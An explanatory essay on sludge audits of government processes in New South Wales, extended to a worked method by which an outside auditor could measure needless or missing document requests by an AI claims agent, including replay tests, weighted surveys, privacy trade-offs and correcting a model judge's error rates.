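"Sludge" is needless friction that makes it harder for people to do what they are trying to do. In a sludge audit, a team goes through a process step by step as a user would, and records how long each step takes and how difficult it is. The government of New South Wales in Australia has developed a standard method, which the OECD's *Fixing frictions sludge audits around the world* recommends trying. The OECD argues that a standard method makes results easier to repeat and compare, and that teams without expertise in behavioural science can use one.

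In a talk published as the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*, two officials said that teams across New South Wales had completed more than 110 audits. The first audit at Heritage NSW, which protects historic places, led to a change that cut 41 hours from the time needed to process certain planning referrals. That figure measures the agency's time, not applicants' effort. The NSW Government's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* reports time saved by the public in a programme that gives away trees. Changes to the process reduced the time customers spent by 73%, a saving worth $213 per order.

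A walk-through can also reveal problems that staff have stopped noticing. One Heritage NSW employee tried to nominate an item for the state's heritage register and found the process nearly impossible, despite working for the agency that runs it.

The auditors learned that agencies sometimes make a form difficult on purpose to keep out ineligible people. In their experience, this makes the process harder for everyone and doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. This observation comes from audits rather than an experiment, but it fits the evidence from the US disability offices.

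An audit helps only once somebody acts on it. At the time of the talk, Heritage NSW had completed 11 audits and had seven under way, but most of the resulting changes were still to come. It had also written sludge audits into employees' annual performance plans. That keeps the audits a priority, but it could reward staff for completing them even if applicants notice no difference.

An audit of an AI agent's requests has to start from a sample of real cases. The agent may word its request differently for each claimant and ask follow-up questions that nobody planned, so a team can't see what claimants experience by going through the process once, as it could with a form that has the same questions for everyone.

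### An audit that an outsider could run

Suppose an organisation's agent decided 10,000 claims of about $200 each last year and asked for a receipt in 2,000 of them. A regulator or independent researcher with access to the files could audit these requests as follows.

The auditor first draws two random samples: 200 claims in which the agent asked for a receipt and 200 that it decided without asking. The second sample is needed because an audit of only the agent's messages would find needless requests but miss most of the cases in which the agent should have asked and didn't.

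For each request in the first sample, the auditor searches the records that the agent could lawfully have used, as they stood on the day of the request. If the card records already showed the purchase in 60 of the 200 cases, those 60 requests were needless.

For the other 140, the auditor replays the decision in a copy of the system that can't send messages or money. The agent receives the same file with different answers to its request: a receipt that matches the claim, a receipt for a smaller amount, and no receipt. If it makes the same decision each time, it didn't need to ask. A model can decide differently even when nothing has changed, so the auditor has to repeat each version and check whether changing the answer changes the decision more often than chance does. The replay must use the original model and instructions, so the organisation has to keep both.

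If the decision did not depend on the answer in 30 of these cases, 90 of the 200 requests (45%) were needless. The margin of error is about seven percentage points.

An answer can change the agent's decision even if the request for it was improper. The earlier question about debt, for example, would pass the replay test if the agent treated debtors more strictly. So the auditor also has to check each request against the organisation's rules and the legal tests of necessity.

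The second sample needs the reverse test. The auditor looks for facts the agent didn't have, replays the decision with different plausible values, and notes the cases where the decision changes. Suppose there are 20 such cases, and contacting the claimants shows that the agent got eight wrong. At $14.50 a request, asking all 20 would have cost $290 and, if nobody had given up, prevented $1,600 of wrong decisions. Eight errors in a sample of 200 suggests about 320 among the 8,000 claims decided without asking, although with so small a sample the true number could easily be 150 or 600.

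### Reaching people who gave up

To find out how much of a burden the requests place on people, the auditor can use the questions suggested earlier for the organisation's own survey. People may answer more frankly if the survey doesn't come from the organisation that holds their money.

If 15% of the people asked for a receipt gave up, a random sample of 200 would include only about 30 of them, and many of those won't reply. The auditor should therefore contact more of the people who gave up than their share of the total, perhaps 150 of them and 150 who replied, and then correct for this in the averages. If 30% of those who gave up and 4% of those who replied found the request very upsetting, the overall rate is:

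*0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 4% = 7.9%*

Without the correction, the figure would be 17%. If the auditor surveyed only the people who replied to the agent, it would be 4%. The survey should also establish whether those who gave up had valid claims.

Averages can hide who bears the burden. If a tenth of claimants aren't fluent in the organisation's language, an overall abandonment rate of 10% could mean that 28% of them gave up, compared with 8% of fluent speakers. The NSW Government's *Sludge Academy paves the way to better government services* notes that sludge often has a greater impact on people who are under stress or disadvantaged. The auditor should report the results by language, age, disability and income where the samples are large enough. The claims agent shouldn't ask about most of these, but the auditor can ask in a voluntary survey and not share the answers with the organisation.

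Speed can also be a misleading measure when people have a choice between an AI and a member of staff. Alex Galassi, who manages sludge audits in New South Wales, warned in the talk that a faster AI option isn't necessarily a fairer one. Finland has developed a scale that measures how hard a chatbot is to deal with, and an auditor could add it to the survey.

### What the audit costs in privacy

Replaying a decision requires the complete file, which may include card statements, medical letters or a death certificate. Keeping every file for this purpose is meant to protect claimants, but it increases the harm that a leak would do to them.

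The organisation can reduce this risk by keeping complete files only for a random sample. In the example, the audit needs 400 of the 10,000 files, or 4%. Software should choose the sample, so that staff can't leave out embarrassing cases, and should copy each file when the agent decides, because the records may change later. For the remaining claims, the short log suggested earlier is enough if it also records why the agent asked and where it had searched. The organisation should tell claimants about the sample and delete the files after the audit.

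Anthropic protects privacy differently. A model reads the conversations and groups similar ones, and Anthropic's staff see the groups without inspecting the underlying data. Anthropic has since published another privacy-preserving analysis, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The drawback of having a model group the conversations is that people can't check its work against the originals. The earlier analysis also left out groups of customers' agent actions that involved too few customers. A similar rule in a claims audit could hide an intrusive question that an agent asked only a dozen people.

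### When the auditor relies on a model

Reading thousands of conversations takes people a long time, so auditors will want a model to judge which requests were needless. Even a fairly accurate judge can greatly overstate how common a rare problem is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests were needless, and the judge is right 90% of the time about both needless and necessary requests. It would flag 90 of the needless requests, but also 90 of the 900 necessary ones. The auditors would report that 18% of requests were needless when the true figure is 10%.

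The auditor can correct this by having people label a random part of the sample without seeing the model's verdicts. If they find that the judge flags 90% of needless requests and 10% of necessary ones, the true share is:

*(18% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%) = 10%*

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at about the same rate in every group of cases. Anthropic found that its classifier, Claude, was nearly always right when it concluded that no human was involved in an agent's action, but sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. A judge might similarly be accurate about fluent claimants but poor at understanding those who write in a second language, so people should label cases from each group.

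Questions the agent should have asked but didn't are probably the hardest for a model to judge, because a judge built on the same model as the agent may overlook the same gaps. The people checking the judge's work should therefore also read some of the cases where it found nothing wrong.
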